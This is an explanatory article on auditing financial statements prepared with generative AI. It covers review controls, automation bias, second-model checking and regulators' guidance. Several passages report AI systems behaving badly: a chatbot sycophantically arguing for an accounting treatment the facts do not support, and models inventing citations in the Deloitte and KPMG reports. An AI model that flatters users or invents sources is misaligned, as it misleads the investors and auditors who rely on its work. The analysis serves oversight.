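Auditors have less to do for the chief executive's letter and management's discussion of the year. According to the staff summary of the IAASB's *ISA 720 (Revised), The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Other Information* (2015), they must read this text, compare selected amounts with the financial statements, consider whether the text fits what they learned during the audit, and stay alert for other apparent errors. In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* (2017) similarly requires them to read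 the text for material inconsistencies with the financial statements, but they don't have to corroborate it.

Comparing amounts won't catch an error in the wording around them. Suppose the manufacturer raised its prices by 8% and sold 3% fewer pumps, so revenue grew by about 5%. The AI-drafted letter reads "demand for our pumps grew 5%". The percentage matches the accounts, but demand fell. A junior auditor who only compares the figures will miss this error, which a colleague who tested the sales records would probably notice.

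The UK's newest standard on this text, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 720 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), addresses several of these problems. It suggests that auditors compare the words as well as the amounts and consider whether different wording implies a different meaning. It lets less experienced staff compare the amounts, but notes that an experienced auditor can often judge the rest from memory of the audit, including the board minutes.

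The UK standard applies to periods starting on or after December 15, 2026. It requires the auditor to understand, as far as necessary, how the company prepares the text, which gives her a reason to ask whether AI drafts it. She must also identify any legally required information that the company has left out. Text can also be misleading if it raises a subject but omits something that readers need to understand it. A paragraph on the manufacturer's "strong relationship with its bank" would be hard to defend if it didn't mention the broken covenant.

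If the company refuses to correct a material inconsistency, an auditor under the international standard can describe it in her report or resign. A US auditor has to tell the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. She can then add an explanatory paragraph to her report, refuse to let the company use the report, or resign.

### Memos that argue for one treatment

Accountants usually write a memo when a transaction is unusual or the rules require judgment. Suppose a customer orders $3 million of pumps on December 20 and asks the manufacturer to store them until the customer's new plant opens in March. The pumps cost $1.8 million to make, so recording the sale in December adds $1.2 million to this year's profit, which is more than the auditor's materiality threshold.

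US and international rules allow the manufacturer to record revenue before delivery in such a case if the customer has taken control of the pumps and the arrangement meets four further conditions. The storage must have a real reason, such as the customer's request. The pumps must be identifiable as the customer's and ready to ship, and the manufacturer must be unable to use them or send them to anyone else.

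The controller asks a chatbot to explain why the company can record the sale in December. The memo quotes the customer's email, describes the labels on the crates, confirms that the pumps are ready and states that they "are reserved for the customer". But the contract lets the manufacturer send these pumps to another buyer and replace them before March, so the sale fails the fourth condition and the company can't record it in December.

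The chatbot did what the controller asked. AICPA & CIMA's *Accounting Research & AI* (August 2026) warns about this tendency to agree with the user, which AI researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The summary also warns that accountants can rely too much on research done with AI, even though it helps them find and combine information. In a poll at an AICPA conference, audit and accounting research was the most common use of AI by a substantial margin. The audience may not be typical of the profession, and the poll doesn't measure how many companies use AI to write the memos they give their auditors.

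The controller can test a persuasive memo by starting a new conversation, giving the chatbot the same facts and asking why the sale belongs in March instead. If the second memo is as convincing as the first, the quality of the writing is not evidence for either answer. The anonymous practice guide *Let AI widen the accounting search, not decide the answer* (2026) recommends such paired requests. The guide has no official standing, but the test is sensible and takes a few minutes.

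Published tests provide little evidence of how often current models misapply accounting rules. In *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave multi-step accounting problems to two older models. GPT-4 answered 16.58% correctly and GLM-4 21.78%. Those rates are out of date, because newer models did much better on the month-end tasks described earlier. The pattern of errors is more useful than the rates. More than half of the errors came from misunderstood principles or gaps in the models' grasp of concepts, and such errors often spread through the rest of the answer. A model drafting a memo can likewise choose the wrong month and then calculate $1.2 million correctly.

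### What to ask for with a memo

An auditor can ask for the text of the rule, copied from the official source. In the US, that source is the Accounting Standards Codification, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board maintains. A chatbot's summary of the storage rule might list only three of its four conditions. The auditor should open the original herself and check that the version applies to this company and this year, since a model may quote a real paragraph that has been superseded or is not yet in effect.

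The auditor can also ask which alternatives the company considered. A useful memo gives the best case for March and explains why the company rejected it. If the company never considered March, the auditor has to make that case herself before she can judge the company's conclusion.

The most useful request may be for the facts that would change the answer. For the stored pumps, the answer would change if the contract allowed the manufacturer to send them to another customer. Once the memo states this, the auditor knows which clause of the contract to read. If the controller can't name any fact that would move the sale to March, he probably hasn't understood the rule he is applying.

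Even a good memo only documents management's reasoning, so the auditor still has to establish what happened by reading the contract and checking whether the pumps are in the warehouse. AS 2810 requires the auditor to consider evidence that contradicts the company's position as well as evidence that supports it. The standard also lists bias in choosing and applying accounting principles as a form of management bias. As with estimates, this bias may show only across several judgments, for example if all six of this year's memos favor the treatment with the higher profit. Seeing the prompts would help the auditor detect it, because asking AI to explain why a treatment is right can produce a different memo from asking whether it is right, even when the facts are the same.

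### Invented and misread citations

*False info, real problems* (Gaetano, September 2026) reported that even the world's largest accounting firms had not stopped AI from inventing information. Invented citations have also reached the courts. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* uses Clinco, a 2026 US Tax Court case, to warn tax professionals that invented legal authorities can make a taxpayer's case collapse.

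An auditor takes longer to catch a misread citation than an invented one, because the cited paragraph exists and she has to read it closely to see that it doesn't support the memo. Checking only a few citations is risky. If two of a memo's 20 citations are wrong, an auditor who checks five at random has a 55% chance of missing both. Companies write memos about judgments that could be material, so it makes sense to check every citation the conclusion depends on.

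A false citation doesn't prove that the conclusion is wrong. It does suggest that nobody at the company opened the source.

### Deloitte Australia's 2025 report

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from an audit firm's consulting work, not an audit of financial statements. Australia's employment department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the rules and IT system it uses to penalize welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered a 237-page report in July 2025.

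Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors because he knew the field. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), he read that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book he had never heard of, with a title outside her field. He alerted the media, and in August a journalist sent the department a list of doubtful references.

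The correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) includes that list. The report cited one nonexistent book attributed to Crawford on five pages and a second on another page. It also cited an article attributed to a different scholar, with volume, issue and page numbers, that did not seem to exist either. A fourth reference gave the wrong title for a real article. According to the journalist, Deloitte had used this article to justify a principle of software design, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

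The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyze computer code, but the errors came from other uses. In a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that its staff had used generative AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the project: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting their source list and draft citations. A finance team might not think to record formatting as a use of AI because it looks harmless. Anyone checking citations should check the final version, because a tool can introduce errors into a correct draft during final formatting.

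Deloitte's accounts of the review are hard to reconcile. In the September letter, Deloitte said its review of the AI output had followed the firm's training and policies, and had corrected some errors but missed others. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologized to the department, and the firm's chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

The department asked Deloitte to repay the final installment of A$97,587.11, and Paoli reported in October that Deloitte would do so. The whole report cost about US$290,000. Deloitte corrected the references and the court summary but stood by its findings and recommendations. These may well be right, but readers had less reason to believe them once some of the cited support turned out not to exist.

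In a similar case, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, found fabrications and mangled citations in it, according to *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026). KPMG's report was not audit work either.

### AI-drafted errors in company filings

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of a company correcting its audited financial statements because AI had drafted false or incomplete text. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because a company that corrects a note has to describe the error but normally not the software that drafted the note. Accountants, lawyers and auditors also correct many drafts before publication.

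Some errors may go unnoticed. Rudge recognized an invented book because he knew its supposed author's work. To check the pump manufacturer's loan note, a reader would have to get the loan agreement, find the covenant and calculate the ratio. US public companies often have to publish their important loan agreements, but few investors are likely to read one if the note looks complete.

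## Whether human reviewers or a second AI catch the errors

The pump manufacturer would have published its loan note without mentioning the broken covenant unless someone at the company had read the loan agreement first. Companies usually give this job to a manager who reviews work that others prepared. As AI prepares more of the work, companies depend more on these reviews, and some use a second AI for part of the reviewing.

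### What auditors ask of a management review

*Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) defines a management review control as a review in which knowledgeable staff examine aggregated financial information or estimates to detect misstatements "at an appropriate level of precision". Examples include comparing a month's costs with the budget and judging whether a warranty estimate is reasonable. The review depends on the underlying data and the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer under pressure to reach a profit target may give too little weight to bad news.

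According to BDO's 2019 *Management Review Controls Mini Guide*, a company should be able to describe the steps the reviewer takes, the size of difference that triggers an investigation, and the evidence that the review took place. It should also be able to explain how the reviewer knows that the data are complete and accurate, and whether anyone could have changed them between the preparer and the reviewer.

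The size of the difference that triggers an investigation matters most for small, steady errors. The maintenance company's AI agent recorded 60 repairs a month as equipment, so monthly expenses came to $1.47 million instead of the $1.5 million that the job sheets implied. A controller who investigates only differences above 5%, or $75,000, would never look into this $30,000 difference. With a trigger of $25,000, which is the company's performance materiality of $300,000 spread over 12 months, the controller would have caught the error in January.

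BDO notes that a more detailed review needs a lower trigger, because small differences add up. To review the company's ten branches separately, the controller would need a trigger of about $2,500 per branch.

A low trigger works only if the expected figure is accurate. If monthly expenses normally swing by $60,000 for harmless reasons, the controller will have to investigate most months and may stop looking closely. He can reduce this problem by also tracking the year-to-date difference, because harmless swings partly cancel out over several months while the agent's error grows by $30,000 every month.

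### Two records of the same review

A signature shows that somebody signed. It looks the same after two hours of work as after ten seconds, and BDO advises companies that the evidence has to go beyond it. Suppose two controllers each review the maintenance company's January expenses and leave these records:

| What the auditor wants to know | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewer look at? | "January expenses" | Ledger expenses of $1.47 million, against $1.5 million expected from job sheets and price agreements |
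| What difference triggers follow-up? | Nothing stated | Any difference above $25,000 |
| Did he check the data? | Nothing stated | He ran the ledger report himself and agreed the number of job sheets with the dispatch system |
| What did he find? | "Looks reasonable" | 60 repairs, totaling $30,000, in the equipment account |
| What did he do? | Signed on February 6 | Moved the 60 entries, had the agent's instructions corrected, checked 100 new entries, and signed on February 6 |

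Record A would not satisfy an auditor, even if the controller did everything that record B describes. With record B, the auditor can run the same ledger report, recalculate the difference, look up the 60 corrections and see that the control caught a real error. She has less to examine in a month with no difference above the trigger, so she might repeat the comparison herself.

Managers have some reason to resist requests for more paperwork. Fogarty and colleagues conducted 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight with the companies' audit teams. The company staff complained that detailed notes on a judgment lead to more questions from auditors and then more notes, with little improvement in the control. Eight companies are a small sample, and staff who have to write the notes are not neutral about their value.

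A chatbot can write something like record B in a few seconds, so the number of notes is now a worse guide to the quality of a review. The auditor should therefore value the parts she can check against other sources, such as the 60 corrections in the ledger and the system's record of who ran the report. Many companies may find this evidence hard to produce. EY observes that many organizations can control the final output of an AI-assisted process but can't consistently provide evidence of how they reached the decision.

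### How often people miss AI errors

Even a well-documented review can miss errors. Data on how many AI errors accountants or auditors catch is hard to find, so the best available evidence comes from related kinds of work.

In an experiment Raymond Panko published in 1999, students searched a spreadsheet for errors he had planted. Those working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. If the maintenance company's reviewer also caught 63% of the 60 wrong entries, 22 would remain each month, or about $133,000 a year.

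Panko's students did not see an AI's answer first, and people who do may accept it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Solving it required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for those who used it.

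A 2025 experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found a similar effect among 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI. Half received sound chatbot advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The average diagnostic score was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The physicians resisted some of the bad advice, but their training did not fully protect them from it.

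Unlike these participants, accountants can often settle the question by opening an invoice, but many won't have time. A reviewer who spends two hours on the maintenance company's 3,000 monthly entries has 2.4 seconds for each. Checking an invoice for every entry, at one minute each, would take 50 hours.

A more accurate AI could also make its remaining errors harder to notice. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures crowded with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading journal entries is a different task, but a reviewer who has seen 500 correct entries in a row could easily stop expecting a wrong one.

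A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Suppose it slips 40 wrong entries into the review queue over a quarter, keeping them out of the real ledger, and the reviewers catch 28. Their detection rate is 70%, though with only 40 entries the true rate could be anywhere from the mid-50s to the low 80s. The planted entries should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because reviewers who catch obvious typing errors may still miss a repair recorded in the equipment account. An auditor would learn more from this test than from a policy that requires staff to review AI output.

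Holmstrom and Peters suggest in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* that using AI on one task may make an auditor less careful on the next. They reason that automation makes auditors less motivated by leaving them with less control over their work, fewer chances to learn by doing it and less contact with colleagues. They cite earlier research which found that auditors whose interest in the work was more prominent considered more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

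Their paper proposes two experiments and reports no results. In one, junior auditors either work through a task on a bank's loan losses themselves or prompt an AI to do it, then answer questions about their motivation and take a short reasoning test. In the other, more senior auditors do the loan task in one of the same two ways before making a separate audit judgment. Half of them first rank reasons for finding their work interesting, which tests whether this simple exercise offsets any harm from the AI.

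If the prediction is right, an auditor's AI could perform its task perfectly and still weaken the audit. But the prediction could be wrong, because auditors freed from dull work might have more energy for difficult judgments. The experiments on estimates also found that some auditors trust AI too little, which could lead them to check it more closely.

### COSO's five ways to validate AI output

Human review is one of five approaches that COSO lists for validating AI output. It recommends choosing a combination according to the risks, the purpose of the control, the complexity of the system and the other controls in place. At the maintenance company they could work as follows:

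| Method | What the company might do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Have an accountant redo all the classifications, or a sample of the exceptions | Wrong entries outside the sample, and plausible ones inside it |
| Performance testing | Run the agent on 500 old invoices with known answers, including unusual ones | Kinds of invoice that the test lacks, and later changes to the agent |
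| Multi-model validation | Have a second AI model or a fixed program classify the same invoices | Errors that both make |
| Data analytics monitoring | Set an alert for unusual changes in the equipment account | An error that has been there since the first month |
| Third-party validation | Hire an outside firm to review or certify the agent | Errors caused by the company's own data or later settings |

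Monitoring would miss the misrecorded repairs. The agent adds 60 false items to the equipment account every month, so February looks like January and the alert doesn't go off. Monitoring can also miss a slow decline in accuracy. If the agent's accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points a month, no single month looks alarming, but accuracy drops from 98% to 96.8% in a year. COSO warns that ongoing monitoring alone may not detect such drift and recommends separate evaluations with historical and hypothetical data.

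COSO includes comparisons with deterministic benchmark algorithms, meaning fixed programs, in multi-model validation. The rule against recording anything under $2,500 as equipment could serve as one. It would make some errors, such as missing a $4,000 repair, but its result wouldn't depend on the word "replacement", which the agent misinterpreted.

None of the five methods would reliably catch an invoice for a repair that never happened if the accountant, the second model and the outside firm all start from that invoice.

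### What a second model leaves behind

A second model is attractive because it can check every entry for little money. Suppose the agent gets 2% of entries wrong and the checking model misses 10% of errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any error, whatever caused it, the share of entries that stay wrong is:

2% × 10% = 0.2%

The calculation changes if some errors are ones that both models make. Suppose half of the agent's errors are of this kind and the checker accepts all of them, while it still misses 10% of the rest:

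2% × (50% + 50% × 10%) = 1.1%

In general, if *e* is the agent's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that the checker also makes, and *m* the share of the other errors that the checker misses, the remaining error rate is:

e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

For the maintenance company's 36,000 entries a year, averaging $500, the results are:

| Share of errors that both models make | Entries still wrong | Amount per year |
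|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | $36,000 |
| 10% | 0.38% | $68,400 |
| 25% | 0.65% | $117,000 |
| 50% | 1.1% | $198,000 |
| 75% | 1.55% | $279,000 |

Without a checker, the errors total $360,000. A checker that shares half of the agent's errors still removes $162,000 of that. If it missed 5% of the other half instead of 10%, the remaining error rate would fall only from 1.1% to 1.05%. The company would gain far more from a checker that shares fewer of the agent's errors.

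The checker will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 3% of the 2,940 correct entries, it will raise 88 false alarms each month. When it shares half of the agent's errors, it flags 27 of the 60 wrong entries. A person who works through all 115 flagged entries will find that about three in four are correct, and may begin to dismiss later flags too quickly.

To estimate how many errors the two models share, the company has to take a random sample of the entries that both accepted and compare them with the original documents. The agreement rate can't show this, because an entry that both models wrongly accept counts as agreement. In this example, both models accept 2,885 entries a month, of which 33 are wrong. A random sample of 261 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the wrong entries.

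### How many errors different models share

General tests suggest that models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

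The 60% can't replace the 50% in the calculation above because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 50% stands for the share of all the first model's errors that the second one accepts. That share could be lower than 60% if the second model often gets the right answer where the first doesn't, or higher if seeing a persuasive wrong answer leads it to accept errors it would have avoided on its own. The study also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and it didn't test bookkeeping. Still, its results make the assumption of independent errors, and therefore the 0.2%, hard to defend without a test.

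*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, reports that models grading other models' answers tended to favor models similar to themselves, and that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. A company that upgrades both its accounting agent and the model that checks it may therefore have fewer errors overall, but the two models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

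The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, is more hopeful about such checks but gives no error rates. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) says that different models may have different abilities and biases, so one can notice problems that another missed. It also says that the same model can usefully review its own output if the new prompt sets different priorities. It is plausible that this would catch a slip, such as a skipped line, but less plausible that it would catch a misunderstanding of what counts as equipment.

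Models can also make the same errors because they work from the same material. If a scanned invoice cuts off the words "repair of", two very different models may both record the repair as new equipment. The company can reduce this problem by giving the checker other evidence, such as the plumber's job sheet, and by hiding the agent's answer. Asking the checker "What did the plumber do?" may also reveal more than asking "Is this entry correct?", which invites it to agree.

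### When the auditor uses AI to check the company's AI

The auditor may use her own AI tool to reread the company's invoices or contracts. The FRC guidance covers such tools. The regulator published it on March 30, 2026, and called it a world first for a regulator, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026). According to a short overview of the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, the FRC developed the document with a working group that included eight audit firms, to record good practice and lay a foundation for the regulator's future work. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* advises firms to treat following the guidance as a compliance priority.

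The FRC sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories. The tool's output may be deficient, for example because the model invented a contract clause or left one out. The auditor may misuse a good output, for example by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of everything in them. The audit firm's methodology may also let the auditor draw stronger conclusions from the tool than auditing standards allow.

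The FRC describes several ways to reduce the risk of deficient output, including careful system design, a certification process, staff training with rules on use, and human review. A firm can do less of one if it does more of another. For example, staff might review less if a tool has performed consistently well in tests. Firms usually can't inspect the data that an outside developer used to train a model, so tests of the output matter more. The FRC suggests including unusual cases and known weaknesses in the tests, and repeating the certification when an update materially changes how the tool performs.

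The FRC's guidance accepts that an auditor may tolerate more deficient output if the AI procedure still leaves less audit risk than the alternatives would. At the maintenance company, an auditor who reads 149 invoices perfectly will find about three of the year's 720 wrong entries. A tool that reads all 36,000 invoices and catches only half of the errors will find 360. But the FRC warns that a tool's result for each item may be less conclusive than traditional testing, so the auditor can't assume that the tool has tested every invoice as thoroughly as a traditional test would.

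The guidance does not discuss the company's own AI. If the auditor's tool and the company's agent use the same underlying model, she faces the shared-error problem described above, possibly without knowing it. She can ask which model the company uses and test her own tool on errors the company's agent has already made.

### The FRC's example of a contract-review tool

One of the FRC's two worked examples follows an imaginary audit firm that uses AI to choose sales contracts for testing. The tool looks for contracts in which the company might have recorded revenue wrongly, and the auditor then tests those contracts herself. It works in five steps:

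1. A program splits the contracts into numbered passages.
2. A language model extracts passages that may indicate risk, such as refunds, bonuses or payments that depend on a future event.
3. Where an indicator needs judgment, such as when the customer takes control of the goods, the model evaluates the passages with a separate prompt for each one.
4. A calculator turns the results into a risk score for each contract.
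5. The auditor tests every contract whose score exceeds a threshold.

The firm identifies an error that could arise at each stage. The prompt may ask for the wrong content, the model may fail to extract what the prompt asks for or misjudge what it extracts, and the weights and threshold may be wrong. The model has to cite the numbered passage behind each finding so that a person can look it up, which helps with errors in extraction and evaluation. Accounting specialists help write the prompts and set the weights. The firm tests each prompt separately, then the whole tool, on contracts from different industries.

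Suppose the pump manufacturer has 400 contracts, and the tool selects any that score three points or more. A contract gets three points if the seller stores the goods for the customer, two if it includes a right to a refund, and one if its term is longer than two years. The tool will select the $3 million order for stored pumps, which the controller wrongly wanted to record in December. If the prompt never mentions storage, the same contract may score zero, however well the model reads it.

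By default, nobody at the FRC's hypothetical firm reviews the score the tool gives each contract. The firm therefore assumes that the tool will be about as accurate in use as it was in tests, which is reasonable only if the client's contracts resemble the test contracts. The tool can refer a contract to a person when its confidence is low, but this won't catch errors it makes with high confidence.

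The firm can make up for an imperfect tool by lowering the threshold. Say 40 of the manufacturer's 400 contracts are high-risk. A threshold of three points selects 50 contracts, including 32 of the 40, while a threshold of two points selects 90, including 38. With the lower threshold, the auditor has to test 40 more contracts to reach six more high-risk ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what other evidence she has about revenue. She must also stay alert to signs of trouble in the contracts the tool did not select.

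The tool has to read the contracts themselves, because a table made by the manufacturer's own AI would lack any clause the AI missed.

In the FRC's other example, a tool summarizes board minutes, and the auditor still has to read them herself. The firm can therefore accept more mistakes from the tool, but the tool saves less time.

### South Africa's alert and PwC's practice

South Africa's audit regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), issued an alert in October 2025 on the use of AI by both auditors and the companies they audit. Acts Online's *IRBA Issues Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 on GenAI and Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes the alert as non-authoritative guidance on applying the existing international standards. According to a summary for accountants, *IRBA Guidance on the Use of AI in Audits*, the IRBA expects audit firms to use approved tools, set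 minimum training for users, define the duties of the partner in charge and guard against automation bias.

The summary also covers companies that prepare their accounts with AI. These companies may keep no audit trail, govern the tools poorly or be unable to explain their disclosures. Auditors have to assess these risks under the standard on identifying misstatements. The summary links companies' use of AI to auditors' use more directly than the FRC does, but it gives no method for testing one AI with another. Bacudo reports that in the US, the AICPA's practice aid warns that AI can distort evidence and judgments unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and skepticism.

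By PwC's own account in CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit*, the firm builds and trains its own agents, controls the data that goes into them, and puts each tool through a governance process and many pilots before release. A separate evaluation tool calculates performance figures daily and lets users see what an AI tool did at any moment. PwC's *Experience beyond numbers* adds that professionals direct, supervise and review the work.

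An auditor would want daily figures and records of past actions from a client's AI system too. But PwC's own descriptions don't show outsiders how many errors its tools or reviewers miss. In CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's next generation audit* (2025), a PwC representative said that for many tools the bigger measure of success is how helpful they are and whether they speed up the process. Those measures make sense for a tool that books meetings, but the share of errors missed matters more for one that checks a client's AI.

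An effective tool creates a further problem if the auditor shares its results with the company being audited. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, reports that the UK regulator's November guidance warns that sharing such insights can threaten an auditor's integrity, objectivity and independence, though it does not ban the use of AI. If the auditor's tool sends the maintenance company a list of misrecorded repairs every month, and the company's accountants stop looking for these errors themselves, the tool has become part of the company's own controls and the auditor is judging her own work.

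### The argument over whether AI can audit AI

Some accountants doubt that AI can check AI at all. The trade press has debated this claim, for example in a reader's reply, *'AI cannot audit itself' — a response* (Davis, 2026).

One argument against relying on a second AI is that the auditor's tool may make the same mistake as the company's agent, and their agreement would then give the auditor confidence she shouldn't have. She also needs evidence that her own tool works. If that evidence comes from a third model, she needs evidence about that model too, and adding a fourth doesn't solve the problem. The FRC lends these doubts some support, since it expects the inherent limitations of language models to always leave some risk of deficient output.

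COSO, however, lists the ability to help govern generative AI as one of the technology's basic characteristics, because models can cross-check output on a scale that would otherwise be impractical. Reading the maintenance company's 36,000 invoices at one minute each would take a person 600 hours. An imperfect model that reads them all can still find hundreds of errors that no person would have looked for. People also share errors. For example, a clerk and a controller who both learned that a "replacement" is equipment will approve the same wrong entry.

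A person can estimate how often the tool is wrong, without using another model, by comparing a random sample of its answers with bank records, job sheets and replies from suppliers. Auditors test other software in much the same way.

The doubters seem to be right that AI models alone can't show that a check works, but that doesn't justify keeping AI out of the checking. An auditor can have an AI tool search all 36,000 entries, provided she also checks a sample of the ones it accepts and gets some of her evidence from outside the company's files.

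## What happens when the evidence falls short, and who is responsible

Sometimes the evidence an auditor needs does not exist. Suppose the pump manufacturer is a US public company whose auditor must give opinions on both its accounts and its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). On October 1 the company moves its AI tool to a new server, and nobody turns on logging. By December 31 the tool has posted 6,000 entries worth $48 million. The company can't show which model version and prompt produced them, or which ones a person approved.

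The auditor finds the gap in January. Her tests of the first nine months went well, and the company still has its orders, invoices, shipping documents and bank records for the whole year.

She may be able to recover part of the record. The vendor knows when it released new versions of the model, and its bills may show which one the company used. The prompt is harder to establish, because even if the September and January prompts are identical, someone could have changed the prompt in November and then changed it back. Running the tool again on the old invoices won't recreate the log, since it shows only what the January version does. But any entries that differ between the two runs are worth checking.

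### Other controls and extra testing

The auditor can next look for a compensating control, another control that would catch the same errors. AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, requires such a control to be precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement.

Suppose the controller compares each month's sales with the warehouse's shipping records and investigates any difference above $200,000. Over three months, he could miss errors totaling up to $600,000, which is less than the company's materiality of $1 million. If he investigated only differences above $400,000, he could miss up to $1.2 million. The auditor would have to repeat the controller's comparisons to confirm that they worked. The comparisons also don't cover everything the tool does. If it credits a payment to the wrong customer, total sales and shipments stay the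 same, but an overdue balance may appear paid.

For the opinion on the accounts, she can also test more entries directly. An error of $750,000, the company's testing threshold, would be about 1.6% of the quarter's $48 million. If she could rely on the controls enough to accept a 10% chance of missing such an error, she would need to pick 147 dollars at random and find no errors in the entries they belong to. If she couldn't rely on the controls, she could accept only a 5% chance and would need to pick 191. In practice she would need somewhat more, to leave room for errors from the first nine months. She would also start from the shipping documents to look for sales the tool never posted.

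If she finds no errors, she can give a clean opinion on the accounts, and the only effect of the missing log is 44 extra checks. Direct testing is enough here because the original documents survive. Under auditing standards, it is not enough for some risks, mainly where computers process transactions and leave no other record. Suppose the manufacturer also sold a monitoring service, and an AI tool calculated each customer's bill from sensor readings that it then deleted. The auditor could confirm that customers paid their bills, but not that the bills were right. Without evidence about the controls, she might be unable to support that revenue at all.

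### How auditors grade a control failure

The clean result settles the opinion on the accounts, but the auditor still has to decide how serious the control failure was. AS 2201 has three grades:

| Grade | What it means | Whom the auditor tells |
|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | A control doesn't allow staff to prevent or detect errors in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | A failure less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the people who oversee financial reporting | Management and the audit committee |
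| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the controls won't prevent or detect a material error in time | Management, the audit committee and, through her report, the public |

The grade depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large the error could be. "Reasonable possibility" is a fairly low threshold because it covers any likelihood that is more than remote. For the missing log, an error in just over 2% of the quarter's $48 million would be material.

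If the controller's comparison worked with its $200,000 trigger, the auditor might grade the missing log as a significant deficiency. With a $400,000 trigger, or no comparison, a material weakness is more likely. Two competent auditors could still disagree, mostly about how likely an unnoticed change to the tool was. The auditor also has to consider failures together. If five employees share the password for editing the prompt, the missing log is more serious, because nobody can find out whether one of them used it.

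**A material weakness can exist even if every entry is right**, because under AS 2201 the severity of a failure doesn't depend on whether an error occurred. If someone had changed the prompt on November 1 and 4% of the $32 million posted after that date had been wrong, the accounts would have contained $1.28 million of errors that no company procedure would have revealed. The auditor's tests in January can't make up for the missing procedure, because they are not part of the company's controls.

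The 191 correct entries are evidence that the tool works, and the auditor can use them when she assesses risk. But AS 2201 does not let her infer from error-free direct tests that a control is effective. The tool may have posted correctly in a quarter when nobody at the company could have noticed an error.

### The opinion on the controls

If even one material weakness exists at year-end, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on ICFR, which means that the controls were not effective. Under SEC rules, management cannot call the controls effective either. In her report, the auditor describes the weakness and states whether it affected her opinion on the accounts.

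The date of the failure matters because the opinion covers the controls as of the last day of the year. If the log had failed from April to June, the company could have repaired it in July, and the auditor could have tested it over the following months. By December 31 the material weakness might no longer have existed. A company that repairs its log on December 20 has too little time to show that the control works.

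An adverse opinion differs from a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion. If the company had kept the log but refused to hand it over, the refusal would restrict the auditor's work, and she would have to disclaim an opinion on ICFR or withdraw from the engagement. If the log never existed, the more natural conclusion is that the control failed.

### The opinion on the accounts

An auditor who can't give a clean opinion on the accounts has three other types of opinion to choose from. Under the international standards, the choice depends on whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects. US standards are similar.

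| | The problem affects a limited part of the accounts | The problem is pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are materially wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

A qualified opinion means that the accounts are right except for the matter the auditor describes. The pump manufacturer's auditor would have to lose much more than the log before she needed to give one. Even if the company had scanned the quarter's shipping documents, shredded the paper and then lost the scans in the same server move, she could still ask trucking companies for their delivery records and write to customers. Because customers have 60 days to pay, she could also trace most of the quarter's sales to payments by the end of February.

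If she still couldn't support $3 million of sales from one warehouse, the possible error would be material but limited, and she would consider a qualified opinion. If she couldn't support most of the $48 million, which is almost a quarter of the year's revenue, she would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

For US public companies, these outcomes are largely theoretical because the SEC generally doesn't accept annual accounts with a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. The company would more likely file late while it looked for evidence or corrected the accounts. An adverse opinion on ICFR doesn't block the filing. Private companies sometimes publish accounts with a qualified opinion, though a bank that lends to them may object.

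### Inspection findings, enforcement and lawsuits

Public records make it difficult to tell how often AI leads to any of these outcomes. A company that reports a material weakness has to describe it, but can write "insufficient controls over automated entries" without mentioning a generative model. PCAOB inspection reports don't name the companies whose audits they criticize. A company may also fix a control before the formal assessment at year-end. A lack of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that AI rarely weakens controls.

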